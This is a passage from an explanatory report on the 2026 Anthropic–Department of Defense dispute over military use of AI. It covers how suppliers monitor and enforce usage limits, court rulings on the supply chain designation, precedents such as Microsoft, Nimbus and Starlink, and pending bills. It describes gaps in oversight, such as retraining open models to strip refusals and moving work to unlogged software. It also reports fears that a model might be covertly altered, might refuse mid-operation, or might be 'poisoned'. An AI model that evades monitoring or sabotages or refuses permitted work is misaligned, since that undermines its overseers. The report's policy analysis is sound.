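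OpenAI could not verify compliance with all of its limits even if it saw every prompt. A classifier can find a request that mentions a missile, but it cannot establish whether an unpublished Department policy required human control of the weapon that day, or whether an analyst's tracking of Americans was "deliberate". OpenAI's claim is more convincing for obvious breaches, such as a user asking the model to track a named American journalist.

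### Company staff on site

Staff who work alongside the users can learn some of what a prompt leaves out. An engineer who sits with a planning team may hear that the six vehicles in a prompt are armed drones and that nobody plans to review the targets. OpenAI says engineers with security clearances will help the government, with safety researchers "in the loop".

The contract of 27 February describes the engineers' job as helping government employees set up and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations (Biddle). This puts them close to the uses that matter most, but their role is to make the product work. An engineer who keeps asking what a task is for may stop being invited to meetings. Being "in the loop" does not mean that these staff approve each use, which would be impossible with thousands of users.

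A security clearance does not entitle an engineer to see everything classified at that level, and the Department can limit the engineer to one project. The law also forbids the engineer to share secrets with colleagues who lack the right clearance. If the engineer saw a breach, the company's lawyers might not be able to learn enough about it to decide whether to act. The contract could partly solve this by naming a few cleared lawyers and executives and giving staff a protected way to report to them.

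### Logs and audits

Logs record who used a model, when, and what they asked. An investigator can use them to connect requests that seem harmless separately and to compare those requests with what happened afterwards, but logs cannot block anything. In the phone location example, an auditor with the logs and the Department's purchase records could establish that the phones belonged to Americans, which no classifier could have detected from the prompts.

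An audit requires someone to keep the logs and let the auditor read them. Claude Gov's risk scores are one such record, and the interested party cannot see them. If a contractor deletes logs after 30 days, an annual audit will miss most breaches. Users can also move the important step to software that keeps no log.

The audit mentioned in the court record was the Department's check of Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government's lawyers did not claim that it had found any. A supplier would also want an audit of the customer's conduct. The Department has good reason to keep a company's employees out of its operational files, because the files may identify informants or future targets. A cleared inspector from outside the company could read them and report only whether the use complied with the contract. The inspector would need to be independent of the commanders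 under review, and the supplier would have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

### Withholding updates or ending the contract

A supplier that discovers a breach can stop providing new versions, but this has no immediate effect on a model like Claude Gov, because the deployed copy does not change or degrade by itself. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The Department would miss later improvements, which gives the supplier some bargaining power, but it could continue the prohibited use with the model it has.

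Ending the contract removes the Department's right to use the model, but the model stays on the Department's computers until someone deletes it. A supplier without access to those computers would have to rely on the Department's word that the model had been deleted. If the supplier sold the model through a partner such as Palantir, it might also need the partner's cooperation.

OpenAI says that it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. Because it hosts the model, it could presumably stop the service the same day. That makes the threat more credible, but a government might fear it because a sudden cut-off would also stop permitted work, such as translations or warnings that troops needed that night. A contract can reduce this danger by letting the supplier suspend a single account or function and requiring notice before any broader suspension.

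Technical enforcement can also count against the company. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court that upheld one of Anthropic's designations treated training Claude to refuse tasks as a way of "manipulating" it. The article warns that, on this reading, a supplier's ability to cut off a customer who has not paid could also count as a supply chain risk.

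### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications. This was a rare public case of a large supplier enforcing its terms against an armed force. The previous month, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that the unit was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system had been running since 2022. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help choose targets for air strikes in Gaza.

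Microsoft did not discover this itself. In May 2025, after an earlier review, it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers do on their own servers. After the August reports, it hired an outside law firm and began a second review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, contracts and internal messages, but did not open the customer's files, which Microsoft regards as private.

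Those records supported parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

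Microsoft disabled some subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and continued its other work for the Israeli military. The unit had reportedly already moved its data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first reports. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the cut-off did not damage the military's operational capabilities.

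Microsoft could switch off the services because it ran them, and in that respect the case supports OpenAI's argument. The case is much less encouraging about detection, because Microsoft hosted the recordings for about three years and confirmed the use only in a review prompted by leaks and press reports. OpenAI may do better, since it says it will run classifiers on its service, which is more than Microsoft did with its customer's stored files. But the unit's move also suggests that an armed force can change suppliers if it has a few weeks' warning and another supplier is available.

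### Nimbus and the promise not to withdraw

A customer can also make the supplier give up the right to withdraw. In 2021 Israel signed Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion, with Google and Amazon. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in October 2025, partly from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the contract bars both companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if they conclude that the government has broken their terms of service. A company that suspended or restricted access would reportedly face financial penalties.

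Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they expected employees, shareholders or activists to press the companies to leave. A state that moves its tax records and hospital systems to a foreign company's servers understandably wants assurance that protests will not end the service. But the same terms would also protect a surveillance project on those servers. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

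If the reports are accurate, better detection would achieve little under Nimbus, because Google or Amazon could prove a use like Unit 8200's and still have no contractual right to stop it. An "any lawful use" clause has a similar effect because, although the supplier can still object to a breach, far fewer uses count as one.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot switch these copies off, update their safeguards or see how people use them. A drone maker could shrink such a model and install it on its drones, where no cloud provider could interrupt it. Users can also retrain the model, and a fairly small number of examples is often enough to remove most of its refusals.

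The only remaining limit is the licence, and some licences do not restrict use. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but had no practical way to stop it. Meta had apparently learned of the use because the researchers published a paper on their work. Within days, Meta changed its policy to let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

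To enforce such a licence, a developer must identify the user, prove which model they used and find a court with power over them. If the user is a foreign army, the developer will probably fail at the last step, if not earlier. A US agency is easier to identify, but when the federal government infringes a copyright, the owner can ordinarily claim money but cannot get a court order to stop the use. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. The licence has most influence over companies that operate openly, such as a defence contractor that may obey it to protect its reputation and avoid a lawsuit.

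## What a government can do when a supplier refuses its terms

The Department does not have to buy a product on terms it dislikes. By 2026, though, contractors had built Anthropic's Claude into the Department's classified systems. When Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions, the Department did much more than stop buying, and two federal courts disagreed about whether its actions were legal.

### The options and their legal limits

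The mildest response is to buy elsewhere. An agency can put "any lawful use" in its requirements, and a supplier that refuses the term loses the sale. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", though she ruled against it on nearly everything else. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made the same point in Washington. In practice, the agency needs another supplier whose model is good enough and approved for classified networks.

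An agency can end an existing contract. Federal contracts commonly let the government terminate "for convenience", without alleging fault. The government then pays for the work done and the cost of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected from the unfinished work. The First Amendment limits the government's power to end a contract because of what the supplier said, although courts give the government more latitude as a customer than as a lawmaker.

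If the Department had ended its own contract, it would still have had Claude in products supplied by Palantir and others. The government ordinarily excludes a company from all federal work through debarment, which requires notice, a chance to reply and a cause such as fraud or a serious failure to perform, and refusing a new contract term is neither. Debarment also stops contractors from giving the company subcontracts worth more than $45,000, except for commercial off-the-shelf items. The commercial version of Claude may well be such an item, so contractors might still have been able to buy it after a debarment.

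Two supply chain statutes let an agency exclude a product without debarring the supplier. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252"), because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code in military networks. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. To exclude a product, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered.

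The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over information technology more generally. An excluded company has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

An exclusion can cover contractors' work for the Department, so a company that builds a command system may have to remove Claude from it. Neither statute lets the Department control the rest of a contractor's business. A firm that sells boots to the army can keep using Claude to answer its civilian customers.

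The harshest option is to compel the supplier. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. The government has mostly used the Act to get its orders filled sooner, which is a simpler demand than making a company sell on terms it has rejected. The Act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

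An order under the Act could also demand very different things from Anthropic. If it only removed a clause from the contract, Anthropic would lose a right but would not have to do any work. If it required a model that refused less, Anthropic's engineers would have to train one, and the company could object that the government was forcing it to create something against its convictions. The Department never carried out its threat to use the Act, so neither court had to decide what the Act allows.

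### From a question about Venezuela to an ultimatum

For most of their relationship, the Department treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, at a time when Anthropic's usage policy already contained both exceptions. Judge Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the government's record from before the dispute became public.

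One of the Department's grievances was that an Anthropic executive had asked a vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, wrote that the question "even further compounded" Anthropic's hostile posture. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

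Anthropic cannot see how the Department uses its model, so it has to ask somebody to find out whether the Department is respecting the company's exceptions. An officer could still reasonably wonder whether a supplier that asks about one operation will obstruct the next.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He said nothing about the model being unsafe or open to tampering. But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department.

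He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Judge Lin later found these threats inconsistent, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. The inconsistency is serious if the Department feared sabotage, since a government wouldn't force a company it suspected of sabotage to supply software for a war. It matters less if the Department only feared that the exceptions would make Claude unreliable, because a customer that depends on a product it can't fully control might sensibly try either to get the restrictions lifted or to stop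 using the product.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Department had six months to phase it out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour after the order, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

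### Two designations and a phase-out

Other agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

The Department wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael completed on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, one under each statute, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days (by early September) and to write the ban into current and future contracts.

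US forces reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's order. In an emergency motion, Anthropic pointed out that the Department was demanding Claude for up to six more months while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Department could reply that replacing a model immediately in wartime would endanger troops. That is a good reason for a phase-out, but choosing one also suggests that the Department did not expect imminent sabotage.

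By May the Department had signed up eight other suppliers for its classified networks, but parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model first released for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed collaborating on it. The National Security Agency, part of the Department, had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

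Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it, worried about the consequences of remaining customers. These are the company's own estimates, but the government did not rebut them.

### Judge Lin's ruling

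Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because a petition under the 2018 act goes directly to the D.C. Circuit. In California it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. Judge Lin provisionally blocked all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Judge Lin relied largely on the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the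 risk had grown.

The government answered that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly. The meeting of 24 February supports this, because Hegseth linked the designation to the refusal there, two days before Amodei's public statement.

Judge Lin was not persuaded. The exceptions had been in force for two years without causing alarm, and Hegseth made his threat only after newspapers had covered the dispute. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, so she concluded that accepting the term would not have spared the company. This conclusion is weaker than her other points, since Hegseth's ultimatum seems to have offered to spare the company if it accepted the term.

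She also held that the Department should have heard Anthropic before acting. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and the government had shown no emergency. An earlier hearing could have changed the outcome, because Michael assumed in his memo that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered. The company could have corrected that in a letter, but it learned the Department's reasons only after it had sued.

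Judge Lin cited the D.C. Circuit's 18 August ruling that Hesai was entitled to notice and a chance to reply before the government labelled it a "Chinese military company".

Judge Lin then considered whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk under Section 3252, which defines the term as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read the definition as describing covert acts, which are quite different from a company openly stating its terms. On her reading, the Department could not treat a supplier as an adversary just because it considered the supplier stubborn or hard to trust.

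The Department had also skipped steps. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth did not discuss any less intrusive measure in his six identical letters to congressional committees. One obvious measure was to move to another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help the Department do.

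Finally, Judge Lin found the designation arbitrary, partly because the government kept changing its explanation. On 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in future updates, and the government's lawyers eventually called the threat "model poisoning". The timing also counted against the Department, because Hegseth announced the result on a Friday and the supporting analysis was dated the following Monday.

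Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the President had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no part. She nevertheless set aside the designation and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but they may still end contracts lawfully and choose other suppliers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 act. In April it had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

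On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The 2018 act defines the risk more broadly than Section 3252. The risk can come from "any person" and includes the possibility that this person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that the definition requires no bad motive. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the two judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but thought the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

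Anthropic acknowledges that it trains restrictions into Claude. The majority concluded that the Department could reasonably fear a design that would stop the model from doing work the Department considered both necessary and permitted by contract.

This reasoning applies even without a kill switch. At the hearing in May, Katsas suggested setting that worry aside and said the government was still concerned because "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). A model that never changes after delivery can still refuse a request that nobody tried during testing. The opinion describes the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

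The argument's weakness is that it could apply to any large language model trained to refuse some requests, since nobody can predict every refusal. Anthropic's case differed because the dispute over terms was unresolved. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its speech. It rejected the due process claim too. The 2018 act lets an agency proceed immediately if national security is urgently at stake and hear from the company afterwards. Anthropic had received a decision on reconsideration by 4 June, according to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

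Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that permits an exclusion, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this is probably an error for "did not".

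Her reading has some support because courts often take a general phrase at the end of a list to cover things like those before it. In the 2018 act, "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious functions, so it could mean other kinds of hidden tampering. A defender of the majority could point out that Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older statute and "any person" in the newer one. That change clearly widens the group of people who can pose a risk, but it is weaker evidence about what they have to do to pose one.

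### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, in effect | No |
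| Why the Department acted | Mainly because of public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Measures reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation | The exclusion alone |

The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, and a court can consistently find that Anthropic was not an adversary but might still manipulate a product. Some of the remaining difference comes from the measures each court reviewed. Those before Judge Lin included Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity", which the government conceded no statute supported.

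The courts disagree about motive, and the wording of the statutes does not explain why. Perhaps officials would have excluded Claude over the contract anyway and added the wider ban as a punishment, which would partly reconcile the rulings. But the two courts still conflict, because Judge Lin also found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory, and in practice it overlapped heavily with the exclusion that the majority upheld.

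Judge Lin and the majority also required different amounts of evidence, though both accepted that judges should defer to the government on national security. Judge Lin looked for a concrete reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage a model and that the Department's tests would miss it. She found none, and noted that the Department decides when to install each new version. The majority was satisfied with a reasonable fear about how Anthropic might design its product.

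Someone who thinks a hidden fault could lose a battle will probably prefer the majority's standard. But under that standard, a company can hardly disprove a fear about a model it has not built yet.

### What remains in force

With both rulings in effect, the Department can replace Claude in its own systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the Department, but it can no longer isolate Anthropic from its other customers. A company that builds a tracking system for the Department must leave Claude out of that work, but it can use Claude to plan production in a civilian factory. Other agencies can buy Anthropic's products.

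On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Appeals courts rarely grant such requests. If the full court took the case and agreed with Henderson, the Department would lose its remaining supply chain ground for the exclusion. It could still decline to buy Claude, and could presumably write requirements that products containing Claude would not meet.

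The California case could change too. The government had appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides had asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Judge Lin about retaliation while the D.C. Circuit keeps its view, the Supreme Court would have more reason to step in.

### What a supplier risks by keeping an exception

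On Judge Lin's reading, a supplier that keeps a named exception and defends it in public risks losing only the Department's own business. On the majority's reading, it can also lose its sales to other companies for use in Department work, even if it was candid and had good intentions. A small company that sells mainly to defence contractors might not survive that loss, so it would probably give up the exception before any court heard the case.

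The majority counted the restrictions trained into Claude against Anthropic. This also gives suppliers that want to avoid exclusion an incentive to rely on contracts alone, because a limit that exists only in a contract can't make software fail during an operation. Those suppliers may therefore prefer the kind of limit they have the least power to enforce.

A supplier could instead try to make the model's refusals predictable. It could list before delivery what the model will refuse, let the Department test those refusals, keep the same version in place throughout the contract and promise to add no restrictions without consent. Some of this would only formalise what already happened with Claude Gov. The majority upheld the exclusion anyway, so these promises might not be enough while the two sides still disagree about the terms.

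The 2018 act allows but does not require an agency to exclude a product, so the Department has wide discretion. If OpenAI controls the safeguards on its classified service, as it claims, it arguably has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. The Department has not designated OpenAI, presumably because the two agreed on terms. If they later disagreed, the majority's reasoning could apply to OpenAI at least as easily as to Anthropic, so whether a supplier is designated may depend heavily on its relationship with its customer.

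### SpaceX's limits on Starlink in Ukraine

The Department's fear of interference has a precedent in Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's forces have relied on since 2022. That September, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this, saying the service had not been active there. In early 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

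SpaceX had the kind of power that Michael's memo attributed to Anthropic. Because it ran the network, it could decide where a terminal worked, and an army that depended on the service could lose its link during an attack. Its refusal over Crimea was also a judgement about a single operation, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking to make such judgements. Anthropic's exceptions, however, were general terms that the Department knew in advance.

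The US government responded to SpaceX by buying its services, and in June 2023 the Department confirmed that it had a contract for Starlink in Ukraine. The Department did not designate SpaceX a supply chain risk, and the company is now one of the eight with agreements for classified networks.

The Starlink case differs from the Claude case in important ways: Ukraine's forces were using the service, a different administration was in office, and no other company could offer anything comparable on that scale. The Department found alternatives to Claude within months. A government has good reason to bargain with a supplier it can't replace, even if that supplier can do more to disrupt an operation than a replaceable one could.

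## Who should set the limits: companies, legislatures or treaties

Officials, executives and scholars have argued since February 2026 about whether a company should limit what an army does with its product, or whether a legislature or a treaty could do it better. Most of their arguments apply to any supplier. The two federal courts did not have to decide this question when they considered whether the Department had acted lawfully against Anthropic.

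### The case against company limits

Voters can remove a president who wages war badly, and Congress can question his officials, cut their budget or change the law, but voters can't remove a company's chief executive. President Trump made this argument when he ordered agencies to drop Claude, writing that he would never let a company dictate how the military fights, according to Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. Hegseth and Emil Michael made the same argument in the negotiations, as did the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, in court. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, says that operational control over defence can't rest with "a private permission structure".

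Readers who like Anthropic's two exceptions can test this argument by imagining different ones. A supplier could forbid using its model to defend a particular ally, or rule out all work on submarines because a large investor objects. If six suppliers each wrote their own list, the limits on US forces would depend on which model a headquarters happened to use.

The argument holds only if voters and legislators can find out what officials do. But the Department has not published its contracts for classified networks, its Barrier Removal Board does not have to publish waivers, and officials reportedly planned to delay the Minab report until after the November elections. Hegseth was also appointed, not elected. Democratic control of war is therefore at least as good a reason for Congress to set limits as for the Department to set its own.

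This argument is also stronger against a company that judges individual operations, as SpaceX did over Crimea, than against one that sets its terms before the sale. If Anthropic refuses to let Claude choose targets, officials can still decide to field a weapon that chooses targets using other software.

A second argument is that a supplier's limits could endanger troops during an attack. Suppose the crew at a base uses a general-purpose model to choose which of forty incoming drones to shoot first, and the drones will arrive in ninety seconds. If the model refuses, or the crew hesitates over whether the contract allows the request, people on the base may die. The Department would have no time to replace the model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor who can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates this risk even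 if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

Software that stops during an operation can endanger the crew, but a contract term cannot by itself make software stop, and a model can refuse a request even if its contract has no exceptions. A clear term also does less harm than a vague one, because the crew can learn it beforehand.

Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin in July that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That opacity makes it reasonable to worry about refusals that testers have missed. It is an equally good reason not to let such a model choose whom to kill, and Anthropic's weapons exception would prevent that.

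Excluding a supplier can also leave troops worse off. MeriTalk reports that 17 former senior security officials made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in October in support of Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They said the ruling could cause the government to lose access to advanced AI while it competes with China, and pointed to the Department's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model. The officials had served under both parties, although the best known, such as Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, held their highest posts under Democratic presidents. Their warning is a forecast, and the Department easily found eight other suppliers. But its interest in Mythos suggests that none of them offers an equal model.

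A third argument is that armed forces cannot ask the supplier for permission case by case. An officer under attack could not wait for an answer, and if staff sent a million prompts a day and one in a thousand raised a doubt about the contract, the supplier would receive 1,000 questions daily.

This argument defeats any contract that requires officers to ask the company first, but not an exception that officers can apply on their own. Anthropic denies having wanted officers to ask first. Officers could apply "An officer must mark every target" on their own, but they could apply "no mass surveillance" only if the contract defined "mass".

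### The case for company limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his argument mainly on what a developer knows about its own product. An aircraft maker states the maximum load its plane can carry, and an air force that stays within that limit still commands its aircraft. Similarly, a developer that has tested a model for months may know that the model misreads unfamiliar situations, and can say that it should not pick targets.

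The Department can answer that it runs its own tests and knows far more about combat than its suppliers do. It may also suspect a supplier of presenting a moral objection as a technical one. The supplier could reduce that suspicion by saying which test result would lead it to lift the restriction.

A company's knowledge of its product does little to justify the surveillance exception. Amodei worries that models would be too good at analysing purchased data, so better test results would only add to that worry. The exception therefore depends on his other argument, that the law has not kept up with what models can do.

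In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, agrees that US law on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons has significant gaps, but disagrees about the remedy. She says that updating a directive such as 3000.09 takes too long to keep pace with the technology. Companies have tried to fill the gaps with usage policies, but she thinks contracts are no substitute for public rules, partly because the parties negotiate them in private and without congressional oversight.

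Rosen also notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, who cannot vote in the United States and have no part in the negotiations. Some allied governments are affected too. Rosen writes that the British Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, so a decision in Washington to remove Claude could disrupt the ministry's work.

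A defender of the Department might argue that Congress can leave a gap in the law on purpose. On this view, Congress has known about autonomous weapons for years and has not banned them, so a supplier that adds a ban is overruling the legislature. That argument is fair where Congress has considered a ban and rejected it, but the record on purchased data is less clear. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. A company that sets its own limit on purchased data therefore has no mandate from Congress, but it is not overruling a decision Congress has made.

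The last argument for company limits is that a seller may decline a sale. Thayer accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps a veto over lawful operations. Anthropic's usage policy, however, contained both exceptions before contractors built Claude into those systems. Rosen adds that the Trump administration accepted the restrictions in July 2025 and changed its own terms six months later.

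Thayer's objection still has some force because the Department's dependence on a model grows. A ban on choosing targets barely restricts the Department while the model only summarises documents, but restricts it more once the model is part of Maven. A supplier can answer most of this concern if it states its exceptions before the sale, does not tighten them during the contract and gives the customer time to leave. A company that announced a new exception in the middle of a war would have a much weaker claim to set limits.

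Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a position between the two sides. He said in February that his company shared Anthropic's concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he accepted "all lawful purposes" and presented OpenAI's limits as principles that the Department already reflected in law and policy. He also asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company. This approach leaves officials in charge and avoids six different lists of limits. Its weakness is that limits based on existing law protect only as much as that law does, so Altman's position depends on Congress more than Amodei's does.

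### The American bills of 2026

Supporters of legislation argue that the Department's own rules are too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that the Department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked the two armed services committees to put a firmer rule in the defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets military policy.

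Members of Congress introduced at least six bills on the subject between March and July 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | Uses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill of March 2026 | Slotkin | Launch of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, nuclear decisions |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Nuclear targeting, support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations with external effects, surveillance of Americans |
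| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly, with Subramanyam in the House | Autonomous weapons |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, surveillance |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Autonomous weapons, nuclear launch, monitoring of people in the United States |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Lethal strikes by AI-enabled weapons |

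All six concern the Department's conduct, whichever company made the software. A ban would therefore apply to an open-weight model that the Department had modified itself, where no supplier's contract would limit its use. It would also apply to the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department, but not to the Central Intelligence Agency or the police.

Gillibrand's bill would affect ordinary staff work the most. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) explains that it would require designated people to take every "high-consequence" decision, with documented authority and a practical ability to override or stop the system. An officer who gets twenty seconds to check each name on a target list has the authority and a button to press, but it is less clear that the officer has a practical ability to override the list. The bill would give a court or an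 inspector a reason to examine that question.

The bipartisan House bill by Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs would forbid an intentionally lethal strike by an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon "without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, 2026). Either condition is enough, so a supervised weapon that fires without approval could comply by meeting the first. *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) describes the bill as putting human oversight requirements into federal law, where the Department now has only policy.

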